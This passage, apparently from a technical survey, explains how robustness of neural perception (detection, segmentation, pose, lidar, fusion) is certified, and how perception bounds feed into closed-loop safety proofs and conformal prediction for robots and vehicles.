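The better method uses the fact that IoU falls as any one coordinate moves away from its true value, whatever the other three are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every coordinate is at one end of its interval, so checking at most 16 boxes gives the exact minimum for the given intervals.

The tests of both methods used a small convolutional network that outputs a single runway box. The 40 test images were synthetic views of a Reykjavík runway, resized to 256 × 256 pixels. CROWN supplied the coordinate bounds. The table shows the share of boxes with a proven IoU of at least 0.5. Disturbances are converted to grey levels, assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

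| Disturbance | Interval arithmetic | Exact IoU bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, 0.10 grey levels per pixel | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.15 levels | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise, 0.20 levels | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 1.0 level | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 1.5 levels | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness, 2.0 levels | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The exact method improves the results a lot and adds almost no computing time, because bounding the network takes nearly all of it. But the noise levels are well under one grey level. The network tolerates more brightness change because that disturbance has only one free number. When plain intervals replaced CROWN in the first step, neither method certified any box. Stability was worst when the aircraft was far away, as the 10 × 10 example would suggest. The true boxes in this test covered only 70 to 706 pixels, and a square box of 70 pixels falls below an IoU of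 0.5 if its sides move inwards by 1.3 pixels.

A box with a high IoU can still miss part of the obstacle. If a box covers exactly the left half of a car, its IoU is 0.5, and it would have to be three times as wide, with the same centre, to include the whole car. In general, a box with an IoU of at least t may need widening by a factor of up to 2/t − 1, which is 1.47 for t = 0.81. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) derives a worst-case enlargement factor of this kind and compares it with measured factors for cars in simulated driving images. For collision avoidance, it may be better to bound the box's coordinates directly and require the enlarged box to contain the true one.

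### Median smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs a different rule for coordinates because a vote works only for labels. Averaging the coordinates over noisy copies of the input is risky, since a few wildly wrong boxes can move the average far. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues proposed taking the median instead.

The proof turns each coordinate into a yes-or-no question, such as "is the left edge at or below position y?" The smoothing theorem limits how much a disturbance can change the probability of "yes". For noise of standard deviation σ and a disturbance of l2 size at most ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the undisturbed image:

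$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

If ε is half of σ, these are the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles. If both percentiles lie within 2 pixels of the median for all four coordinates of a 40 × 40 box, the disturbed median box has an IoU of at least 0.81 with the undisturbed one.

The percentiles are estimated from random samples, so the procedure widens the bounds to allow for sampling error. With 2,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001 per bound, the upper limit is roughly the 1,450th smallest value instead of the 1,383rd. A box needs eight such bounds, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.008.

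A detector also returns a different number of boxes for each noisy copy, and the software must decide which boxes belong together before it can take a median. Sorting the boxes from left to right works unless the boxes of two neighbouring objects swap order in some copies, which mixes their coordinates and widens the bounds. As with voting, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector.

### Non-maximum suppression

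Detectors usually produce many overlapping candidates for each object. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this for both main types of detector, those that propose regions and then classify them and those that predict all boxes in one step. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring candidate, deleting every other candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold τ, and repeating with those that remain.

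A small change in scores can abruptly change the result of non-maximum suppression (NMS). Suppose box A overlaps B and B overlaps C, but A and C don't overlap enough to affect each other. If A has the highest score, NMS removes B and keeps A and C. If a slight disturbance lifts B's score above A's, NMS keeps only B. A verifier that has only score intervals must allow for every order those intervals permit. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes an attack called Daedalus that creates false objects by reducing the number of boxes NMS removes. Cohen and colleagues left NMS to future work.

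For the specification "the object is found", one can avoid most of this difficulty. Suppose that for every disturbed image, some candidate of the right class has a high enough score and an IoU of at least t with the true box. If NMS deletes that candidate, it must have kept a higher-scoring box that overlaps it by more than τ (assuming NMS treats each class separately). The quantity 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, so the surviving box satisfies

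$$\text{IoU with the true box} \ge t + \tau - 1.$$

With t = 0.81 and τ = 0.7, the guaranteed overlap is 0.51. With t = τ = 0.5, it is zero, so a proof about the raw candidates may guarantee little about the box the robot receives. This argument doesn't rule out false obstacles either. That would require an upper bound on the score of every candidate in the empty parts of the image.

### Detection benchmarks in the 2026 competition

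The verification competition had a detection benchmark based on YOLOv2, a detector that divides the image into a grid and predicts all boxes in one step. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark network as a much smaller, adversarially trained version that takes 52 × 52 colour images. It predicts five boxes in each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in total. The specification requires at least one of these raw predictions to still identify the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. Their description does not include an overlap threshold or NMS.

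The competition also included the CCTSDB and Collins Aerospace benchmarks. CCTSDB is a collection of Chinese traffic-sign images. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of either benchmark when they wrote their report, so the report doesn't explain which properties the tools had to prove.

| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Queries | Proven by the best tool | Refuted by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
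| YOLO | Colour image of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| CCTSDB | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace | About 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |

On YOLO, α,β-CROWN proved 66 queries, two other tools proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. A deliberately simple tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without case splitting proved only 8, so splitting accounted for most of the gap. Four tools settled all 39 CCTSDB queries, which is less surprising because only two inputs vary.

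The Collins Aerospace benchmark has the largest input in the competition, equivalent to a 640 × 640-pixel colour image. Four tools found counterexamples for all six queries, but this isn't evidence that they could prove a true property at that size. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, describes formal verification of full-sized detectors as infeasible in most cases and uses attacks instead.

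### Segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for instance as road, person or sky. A verifier can bound the set of outputs the network can reach, called the reachable set, which gives a range for each class score at each pixel. A pixel's label is safe if the lowest possible score of its current class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Deterministic tools can do this for small networks, but Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) say in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* that these tools don't scale to current segmentation networks.

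Smoothing can certify pixels by taking a separate vote at each one, but the possible errors add up across votes. A 720 × 960 image has 691,200 pixels, so a failure probability of 0.001 per pixel would allow up to 691 false certificates per image on average. Hashemi and colleagues argue that this problem largely limits probabilistic methods to classification.

The correction requires few extra samples if the votes are clear. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, test whether each pixel's top class has a probability above a fixed threshold, such as 0.75, and abstain on pixels that fail. Showing that one pixel passes the 0.75 threshold, with a failure probability of 0.001, takes 25 unanimous votes. Dividing 0.001 among all 691,200 pixels raises that to 71 votes per pixel, and the same noisy images can be used for every pixel. All certified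 pixels then share an l2 radius of 0.67σ. Pixels near the edges of objects are harder to certify because the noise splits the vote and the method abstains. A count of certified pixels doesn't distinguish abstentions around the edge of a person from abstentions on the whole person, which are more serious for a robot.

Lipschitz networks allow a different specification. Slides from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, ask how far pixel accuracy can fall under a disturbance of norm 0.25, and use networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to answer such questions quickly. To see why a joint bound helps, let rᵢ be the certified radius of pixel i taken alone. If the constant of 1 applies to the list of all scores at all pixels, changing the labels of a set S of pixels requires a disturbance of size ε with

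$$\sum_{i \in S} r_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

Suppose every pixel's prediction has a certified radius of 0.05. A disturbance of 0.25 could change any one prediction, so pixel-by-pixel certificates guarantee nothing. But it can change at most (0.25/0.05)² = 25 predictions at once. This bound is strong for average accuracy but less useful for a distant pedestrian who covers only 20 pixels, because all 20 predictions could change.

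### A guarantee for random disturbances

Hashemi and colleagues handle much larger networks by proving a weaker property. Their method first fixes a probability distribution over the perturbation set, then works as follows for most of their tests:

1. Run the network on 4,000 randomly disturbed copies of the image, compress each list of scores to a few numbers, and enclose the results in the smallest convex shape that contains them.
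2. Run it on 8,000 fresh copies, move each compressed result to the nearest point of the shape if it lies outside, and measure the remaining error in the scores.
3. Enlarge the shape by an error margin that all but one of the 8,000 copies respect.
4. Read off the range of every class score at every pixel and check the labels.

The margin comes from conformal inference, which uses the ranking of past errors to bound a new one. If more than 0.1% of random disturbances exceeded the margin, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that at most one of the 8,000 copies did so. This gives 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of disturbances drawn from the distribution produce scores inside the enlarged shape. The guarantee covers all pixels at once, so it needs no further correction.

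| Images | Input size | Parameters | Share of disturbances covered | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung X-rays | 512 × 512 | 14.8 million | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 304 × 304 | 5.5 million | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid road scenes | 720 × 960, colour | 12.5 million | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 1024 × 2048, colour | 65.9 million | 99% | 3.5 min |

Confidence is 99.7% in every row. The Cityscapes test used a simpler method, without the convex shape, and calibrated it on only 921 copies. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* presents an earlier version of the approach, which trained a small network to imitate the large one. That version ran out of time or memory on the larger disturbances tested here.

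These image sizes are realistic for a robot, but the result is weak evidence about the worst case, because random disturbances rarely come close to it, as with the sampled neuron ranges discussed earlier. Smoothing also samples at random, but its theorem covers every disturbance within the radius. Hashemi and colleagues' guarantee is useful for sensor noise if the chosen distribution matches the sensor, but it doesn't certify robustness over the whole perturbation set, even when the method marks a pixel "robust".

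### From pixels to pose

Many pose estimators, like the landing system described at the start, locate known points in the image (keypoints) and compute the camera pose from them. A certificate has to account for how the disturbance propagates through both steps.

A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels views a runway 45 metres wide from straight ahead. At a distance of D metres, the runway appears w = 45,000/D pixels wide, so the estimated distance is 45,000/w. Suppose a verifier proves that no allowed disturbance moves either edge more than 1 pixel from its true position.

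| True distance | True width in the image | Proven range of the width | Proven range of the distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 m | 45 pixels | 43 to 47 pixels | 957 to 1,047 m |
| 3,000 m | 15 pixels | 13 to 17 pixels | 2,647 to 3,462 m |

With a tolerance of 50 metres, the specification holds at 1 km but fails badly at 3 km with the same keypoint bounds. Distance error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a pixel tolerance alone isn't a suitable specification for a pose system.

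A full pose has six numbers, and the solver finds the values that minimise the mismatch across all keypoints. Linearising the solver around the true pose gives a quick estimate of the worst error, but the estimate is sound only if we add a bound on the curvature it ignores. A sound alternative is to split the keypoint intervals into small boxes and bound the solver's output on each. Four runway corners have eight coordinates, so halving each interval already gives 256 boxes.

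Cohen and colleagues compared their runway-box results with a 2023 study by Kouvaros and colleagues, who verified a network that locates keypoints for aircraft pose. The box detector was certified on all test images for noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ on a scale from 0 to 1, but the keypoint network only up to 10⁻⁸, a few millionths of a grey level. Cohen and colleagues suggest naively combining the results by taking the smaller value as the noise tolerance of the whole pipeline.

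That combination has two gaps. If each stage has certificates for 80% of images, as few as 60% may have both. The more serious gap is that the second network receives an image cropped around the detected box, so when noise moves the box by one pixel, the crop's pixel values can change by far more than 10⁻⁸. A certificate for the second stage must therefore cover every crop that the first stage can produce.

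### What "certifiable perception" means

Yang, Talak and Carlone use "certifiable" for a different kind of guarantee, which applies to the geometric calculation after the network has found its keypoints or matching points. Some of these points are usually wrong, so the solver limits how much each can add to the total error. This makes the calculation resistant to outliers but creates local minima where a solver can get stuck.

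For example, suppose a robot has five readings of one distance: 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 14.0 and 14.1 metres. It scores an estimate by adding up the squared errors from the readings, each capped at 1, and a lower total is better. An estimate of 14.05 has a total of 3.005, and small changes only make it worse, but an estimate of 10.1 has a total of 2.02. A relaxation, usually a semidefinite program, gives a lower bound on the total for any estimate. If that bound is 2.02, it proves that 10.1 is the best possible estimate.

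This certificate applies to the data the robot has just received and needs no perturbation set. It proves that the solver found the optimum, but the optimum is the correct pose only if other conditions hold, such as having enough accurate keypoints. If the three readings near 10 metres came from a reflection, the optimal answer would still be wrong.

Talak, Carlone and colleagues added run-time checks of correctness. One check places a 3D model of the object at the estimated pose and tests whether it fits the measured points. Another tests whether the visible data determine the pose, since a mug with its handle hidden, for instance, looks the same from many angles. A robustness certificate for a live image doesn't show whether the original answer was right. These checks address that weakness, but they don't show whether the next, slightly different image will also pass.

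### Lidar

A lidar scan is an unordered list of points in space. Disturbances can move points, add them (rain or false laser returns), remove them (dark or wet surfaces), or rotate the whole scan.

Many point networks process each point separately and then keep the largest value of each feature over all points. To certify robustness to small movements of the points, a verifier bounds each point's features and takes the maximum of the bounds. Removing a point has no effect unless it supplied one of the maxima. Adding points is a bigger problem, because a single one can raise many features at once.

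Rotation is easier to bound for lidar than for images because it requires no interpolation between pixels. Each point moves along a smooth arc, which a straight line can approximate closely. Turning the scan by 1° moves a point 50 metres away by 87 centimetres, and the line stays within 2 millimetres of the arc. A ball around the point would need a radius of 87 centimetres to cover the same movement. 3DCertify, a verifier from 2021, uses linear approximations of this kind. It certified 95.7% of point clouds for rotations of up to 60° in either direction, though these were point clouds of single objects, not street scenes.

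To certify a label against added, removed or replaced points, one can classify many small random subsets of the scan and take a vote. Suppose an object has 1,024 points, each subset has 16, and an attacker replaces 20 points. A random subset contains none of the replaced points with a probability of 0.73. The attack can therefore change each class's share of the vote by at most 0.27, and the label is safe if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than 0.55. The vote shares are estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

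This works for an object that fills the point cloud but not for a small obstacle in a large scene. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, a person 50 metres away returns about 15 points. No detector can be robust to the removal of any 15 points from such a scan, because those could be all the points on the person. Random subsets of a scan with 100,000 points would almost never contain enough of the person's points to detect them.

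As with images, rotation certificates for recorded scans leave out some effects of a real change of viewpoint. The beams hit new places, nearer objects hide different parts of the background, and some returns disappear.

### Camera and lidar together

Certifying a detector that fuses camera and lidar data requires a perturbation set that covers both sensors. If the vehicle turns, the image and the lidar scan change together, so one angle should control both. Treating the two changes as independent is sound but includes combinations of image and scan that no real turn could produce.

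In *COMMIT* (2024), Huang and colleagues presented what they described as the first certification framework for systems that fuse data from multiple sensors. They apply smoothing with different amounts of noise for the two sensors and divide the range of rotations or shifts into a grid. They certify both whether the object is detected and the IoU of its bounding box. In simulated scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, certified results for fused detectors were at most 48.39% higher than for single-sensor detectors.

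Whether fusion protects against an attack on a single sensor depends on the rule for combining the sensors' outputs. Suppose the robot stops whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle. A certificate that the lidar will detect the obstacle then holds for the pair, whatever happens to the camera image. But an attacker who controls the camera can make the robot stop when there is no obstacle. If both sensors have to agree before the robot stops, false stops are harder to cause, but an attacker who controls either sensor can hide an obstacle.

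Misalignment between the camera and lidar needs its own perturbation set. If the camera image is 50 milliseconds older than the lidar scan, a cyclist crossing at 10 metres per second moves half a metre between the two. At a distance of 20 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the lidar points land 25 pixels away from the cyclist in the image. Each sensor's data can still be accurate, so a certificate that covers only changes to the image and scan around a correctly aligned pair does not cover this error.

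## How does a bound on perception become a guarantee about the robot?

A 2-metre error in a distance estimate may be harmless for a slow delivery robot but dangerous for a fast car. The effect depends on the speed, the brakes and the rule that turns the estimate into a command. A guarantee about the robot therefore has to combine the bound on perception with a model of how the robot moves, and hold at every step of a drive.

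### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the command and then slow it by 6 m/s². It covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres during the delay, and the braking itself takes

$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 18.75 \text{ metres},$$

so it needs 21.75 metres in total. If the distance estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the controller has to brake once the estimate reaches 23.75 metres. The true distance is then at least 21.75 metres.

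Only overestimates are dangerous here. If the estimate is 2 metres too short, the vehicle brakes 25.75 metres from the obstacle, which wastes some time but causes no collision. A specification could therefore allow larger underestimates than overestimates, which may make it easier to prove.

The calculation assumes that a new estimate is always available. At 10 frames per second the vehicle moves 1.5 metres between frames, so the threshold rises to 25.25 metres. Adding another 3 metres would let the vehicle stop in time even if two frames in a row had arbitrarily bad estimates, so perception would have to meet the 2-metre bound in only one of every three consecutive frames.

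Road friction is a larger source of uncertainty than perception error in this example. On a wet road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s², braking takes 28.1 metres instead of 18.75. The extra 9.4 metres are almost five times the allowance for perception, and no certificate for the network covers them.

### From one state to the next

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, write one control step as

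$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\; g(h(s(x_t, e)))\big).$$

Here x is the robot's state (such as its position, heading and speed) and e stands for conditions such as lighting. The camera s turns them into an image, the perception module h turns the image into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and f gives the next state. A proof starts from a set of possible states and bounds each function in turn.

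| Link | What the proof must show |
| --- | --- |
| States to images | The set of images contains every view that the camera could record from these states |
| Images to estimates | For every image in the set, the estimate stays within stated limits |
| Estimates to control | Every such estimate leads to a command within a known range |
| Control to next states | Every such command, applied in any of the starting states, leads into a known set of next states |

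The result is a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in after one step. The verifier then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the reachable sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the number of steps calculated. If a reachable set ever fits inside the one before it, the robot can't leave the earlier set, which is called invariant, and the proof holds for as long as the assumptions do.

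Errors can build up in the proof even when they don't build up in the robot. Suppose a robot is y metres to one side of its lane's centre, its estimate ŷ is always within 0.1 metres of y, and at each step it steers back by half the estimate:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.5\,\hat{y}_t.$$

If the robot starts within 1 metre of the centre, it is within 0.55 metres after one step, 0.33 after two and 0.21 after three. Each step halves the old offset and adds at most 0.05 metres, so in the long run perception errors contribute no more than 0.1 metres to the offset. A verifier that keeps separate ranges for y and ŷ has to allow for y = 1 together with ŷ = −1.1, a combination that would steer the robot away from the centre. Its bounds therefore grow to 1.55, 2.38 and 3.61 metres over the same three steps. It ignores the dependence of ŷ on y at every control step, just as interval bounds inside a network become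 loose by ignoring shared inputs. Linear bounds that express the command in terms of the state avoid much of this looseness.

### Frames that nobody has certified

Certificates for test images don't supply the second link in this chain, because almost all the images from a new drive will lie outside the certified neighbourhoods. A certified accuracy of 60% suggests that about 60% of new images of the same kind could also be certified, but the robot can collide while processing one of the others.

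Certifying each frame as it arrives wouldn't solve the problem even with a fast enough verifier. Wang, Huang and Zhu, in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, point out that a proof of no collision in the next 3 seconds depends on images that the camera hasn't taken yet. They instead bound how much the network's output can change anywhere in its input space X. An output F is globally robust with constants δ and ε if

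$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |F(x') - F(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in X.$$

Most of the certificates discussed so far fix x at one image, but here x can be any image in X, including one that nobody has recorded.

To find ε, a verifier can take two copies of the network, give them inputs that differ by at most δ, and maximise the difference between their outputs. Bounding each copy separately would give a result too loose to be useful. For a single ReLU with inputs from −1 to 1, each copy's output lies between 0 and 1, so separate bounds allow a difference of 1, even if the inputs differ by at most 0.1 and the outputs therefore can't differ by more than 0.1. Wang and colleagues add constraints of this sort between matching neurons in the two copies. They also process only two or three layers at a time and relax all but a selected number of the ReLUs.

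The table shows some of their results on a four-core processor, with δ = 0.001 for networks that predict a car's fuel consumption and δ = 2/255 for digit classifiers. Where no exact answer was available, the last column gives the largest change an attack found on the dataset.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Fastest exact solver | New method | Proven ε | Exact ε, or largest change found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
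| Fuel consumption | 8 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| Fuel consumption | 32 | 74 s | 5 s | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| Fuel consumption | 64 | Over 24 h | 50 s | 0.073 | At least 0.045 |
| Digits, one class score | 1,416 | No result | 4.8 h | 0.578 | At least 0.347 |
| Digits, one class score | 5,824 | No result | 3.5 h | 1.521 | At least 0.519 |

Hours of computation are acceptable because the proof runs once, before deployment. But the bound for the largest network is loose, almost three times the largest change found. And 5,824 neurons is far fewer than the millions in a camera network.

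A known Lipschitz constant also gives a global bound, and at far larger scale, but converting from the l∞ norm to the l2 norm makes the bound weak for this purpose. On a colour image of 24 × 48 pixels, a change of 2/255 in every value has an l2 length of 0.46, so a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could change its output by up to 0.46.

### A perception network in a control loop

Wang and colleagues applied their method to a simulated car that follows another car. A five-layer network, trained on 100,000 images of 24 × 48 pixels, estimates the gap d between them every 0.1 seconds. The controller sets the acceleration to

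$$u = 0.3617\,(\hat{d} - 1.2) - 0.8582\,(v - 0.4),$$

where d̂ is the estimated gap and v is the car's own speed, which they assume it measures exactly. The car is safe while the gap stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and the speed between 0.1 and 0.7, in the model's units.

The distance error has two parts. The network's estimate was wrong by at most 0.0730 on the undisturbed images in the dataset. A disturbance of up to 2/255 per pixel can change the estimate by at most 0.0568, according to the global bound. The total error is therefore at most 0.1298, which alters the commanded acceleration by at most 0.047. Wang and colleagues computed an invariant set for the car and found that the car stays safe as long as the distance error is no more than 0.14, so the design meets this requirement.

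In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacked images, the error never exceeded 0.14 at 2/255. At 5/255 the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car stayed safe, which suggests that this limit is somewhat stricter than necessary. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

The weak point is the 0.0730, because it is only the worst error on a dataset and nobody has proven that it holds elsewhere. Global robustness, like a certificate for a single image, doesn't show that the network's answer is correct. If the error on a new, undisturbed image exceeded 0.0832, only 14% more than the worst observed, the total could pass 0.14 and the safety argument would fail. Proving an error bound for new images requires a link between the state and the image, because the true distance is part of the state.

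### Learning to generate the images

One way to make that link is to train a generative model to produce the camera image from the state. The model can be joined to the perception network or controller, as with the fog generator described earlier, and an ordinary verifier can check the combined network, which has only a few inputs.

Katz and colleagues did this for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the combined network's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables, which run from −0.8 to 0.8 and represent changes in the surroundings. The competition benchmark LinearizeNN uses this network. Its 60 queries test whether the steering output stays within a fixed margin of a linear function of the state in each small region. If it does, the linear functions and their margins can replace the camera,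 the network and the controller in computations of the aircraft's reachable states.

The cGAN (conditional generative adversarial network) benchmark concerns the distance to a vehicle ahead. A generator turns a distance and four latent variables into an image of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and the discriminator from the generator's own training estimates the distance from that image. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, for networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Because the two networks were trained together, a proof shows that they are consistent with each other but gives little information about perception with a real camera.

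Having few inputs also makes it practical to split the range of each one. Cutting each of the taxiing network's four inputs into 10 intervals gives 10,000 cases. A deterministic world model, which has no latent variables and generates one image per state, would leave two inputs and 100 cases. But real images of the same state differ, so the proof would then need a separate allowance for the variation that the latent variables represented.

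Either way, the proof covers only generated images. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) object that the resulting sets may miss states the real system can reach, because a learned model produced the observations. Testing the generator against photographs gives statistical evidence but no proof.

### Calculating the images from geometry

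Estornell and colleagues calculate the images instead. They divide the scene into objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels, and let the state determine how each object rotates and shifts. For one object in front of a background, each pixel has the value

$$\alpha\,c + (1-\alpha)\,b,$$

where α is the mask, c is the object's colour and b is the background. DeepG's lines bound the mask and the colour as the object moves, and CROWN bounds the products and then the controller's output. The bounds on the command and the current states give bounds on the next states.

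The tests covered three standard control problems, with six-layer networks as controllers that took colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images took 4 seconds for a simple pendulum, 17 for a pole balanced on a cart and 26 for Acrobot, an arm with two joints. The largest images that Hsieh and colleagues knew of in this kind of closed-loop proof in 2022 were black and white and had 16 × 16 pixels.

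The reachable sets were useful for several steps but became looser with each one, most clearly for the angle of Acrobot's second arm, whose position in the image depends on both joints. Larger images also tended to give looser bounds, though this may be because each image size needed its own controller. The method requires a known model of the dynamics and a scene that splits cleanly into objects, so it suits simulators. Estornell and colleagues say that a real robot would need further guarantees to account for the differences between simulation and reality.

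In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use geometry to bound a pose estimator's error over a whole region of camera poses. The camera looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. They build a generator with the structure of a neural network, but calculate its weights from the camera's focal length and the object's corners instead of training them. The generator projects the corners into the image and sets each pixel to 1 if it lies inside the outline and 0 otherwise.

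They use the generator to train an ordinary network as the pose estimator, then test it on a grid of poses. If ε is the largest error on the grid, the certified error for every pose in the region is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{bound}} = (\eta + \delta)(L_G L_N + 1) + \varepsilon.$$

Here η is the grid spacing, L_G limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L_N limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The constant δ is needed because poses that differ very slightly can produce identical black-and-white images. Apart from δ, the formula follows from comparing the true pose with the nearest grid pose. The two poses are at most η apart, the estimate at the grid pose is wrong by at most ε, and the estimate changes by at most L_G L_N η between them.

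For example, if η = 0.05, δ = 0.01, L_G L_N = 4 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.4, and 0.25 of that comes from the grid spacing. Halving the spacing would lower the bound to 0.275 but require 64 times as many images, because a pose has six coordinates.

This bound covers every pose between the grid points, unlike a set of certificates for test images. It limits the difference between the estimated and true pose, as the braking calculation requires. However, it holds only under strict conditions: the whole object must be visible, and the black-and-white image may differ from the ideal one only by a limited amount of pixel noise. Other software has to extract that image from the camera's data, and if it labels a shadow as part of the object, the bound may no longer apply. Santa Cruz and colleagues report that pose estimates agreed with the certified bound on real images of a traffic sign, taken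 with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness.

### Working back from the safety requirement

The braking example can also run in reverse. If the vehicle brakes at an estimate of 23.75 metres and needs 21.75, perception may overestimate the distance by up to 2 metres. Hsieh and colleagues calculate such tolerances for every part of a robot's state space:

1. Divide the states into small regions. In each region, fit a linear function that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true value.
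2. Find the estimate closest to this prediction that would make the controller violate the safety requirement, and set the radius r just below that distance.
3. Replace the network with a model that may return any estimate within r of the prediction. The closed loop with this model is safe by construction.
4. Run the real network on fresh images and count how often its estimate falls within r. They call this share the precision.

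They tested the method on a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane at 2.8 m/s. Its perception module includes LaneNet, a lane detector that takes images of 512 × 256 pixels, much larger than those in the proofs above. The network's size hardly matters here, because the method only runs it. Computing the tolerances took 7 to 10 seconds per region.

With the finest division, into 160 regions, precision was above 90% in several regions but close to zero when the vehicle was centred and aligned with the lane. The low values came from the requirement that the tracking error never grow, under which a perfectly centred vehicle can't tolerate any mistake. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the low values at the centre disappeared, but those where the vehicle was near the edge of the lane and pointed further outwards remained. A farm robot that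 drives between rows of crops showed the same pattern under the original kind of requirement.

Step 4 is a measurement, so the real network's estimates can still fall outside the safe range. Each region had at least 300 test images, which gives 90% confidence that the true precision is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Across 160 regions, up to 16 of these bounds could be wrong on average. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading precision as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because they sampled the states evenly and a real vehicle visits some far more often than others. An estimate outside the range doesn't always cause an accident, either. The map of precision is most useful for finding situations where perception needs to improve.

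### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a bound with a stated probability, without a model of the camera or the network. It needs n calibration images with known true values that played no part in training. Sort the n errors by size and use the k-th smallest as the bound, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The error on a new image stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 images and α = 0.05, for example, k is 95.

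The proof requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it is in the first k places with probability k/(n + 1).

A robot needs the bound to hold at every step. Suppose the total risk over 100 control steps may be at most 5%. The probability that at least one bound fails is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, so α = 0.05/100 = 0.0005 per step is enough. This is called a union bound, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent. Since k can't exceed n, the calibration set must satisfy

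$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 = 1{,}999.$$

With exactly 1,999 images, the bound is the largest calibration error. With 19,999, it is the tenth largest, so a single odd image affects it less. At 10 steps per second, 100 steps last 10 seconds. Keeping the same total risk over an hour, or 36,000 steps, would take at least 719,999 images.

The 0.05% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Any particular set of 1,999 images has about a 14% chance of giving a real failure rate more than twice as high. Hashemi and colleagues state a separate confidence level for this reason in their segmentation guarantee, described earlier.

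Calibration can use whole drives instead of single images. If the score for each drive is its largest error in 100 steps, 19 drives are enough for a 5% risk without a union bound. Exchangeability is also easier to defend for drives. Consecutive frames look alike, so 1,999 frames from one afternoon contain far less information than 1,999 from separate occasions.

### Bounds that depend on the state

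A single conformal bound can be much less reliable in some situations than in others. If 10% of the images are from night drives, a 95% bound could fail on half of them and still hold for 95% of all images. The bound can also be too cautious. Distance errors are usually largest far from the obstacle, so a bound for all distances may be 4 metres when 1 metre would be enough at the distance where braking starts. Using the smaller value would lower the braking threshold from 25.75 to 22.75 metres.

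Calibrating separately for each region of states fixes both problems, but each region then needs enough images of its own. With the union bound above, 10 regions would need at least 19,990 images in total. In a reachability proof, the verifier can choose the region by the true state, but a robot in operation has only its estimate of that state, which may place it in the wrong region.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction while the robot is running. The perception module returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. A shield then filters the robot's actions, permitting only those that are acceptable in every state in the set. Suppose a taxiing aircraft may be on the centre line or to the left of it. On the line it could steer left, right or straight ahead,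 but if it is already to the left it must not steer further left, so the shield permits only right and straight ahead. If the set also includes a position far to the right, where only steering left is acceptable, no action remains and the aircraft has to stop or hand over control.

An action is acceptable in a state if, with the best possible decisions afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most λ. For a robot with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of becoming unsafe within N steps is at most

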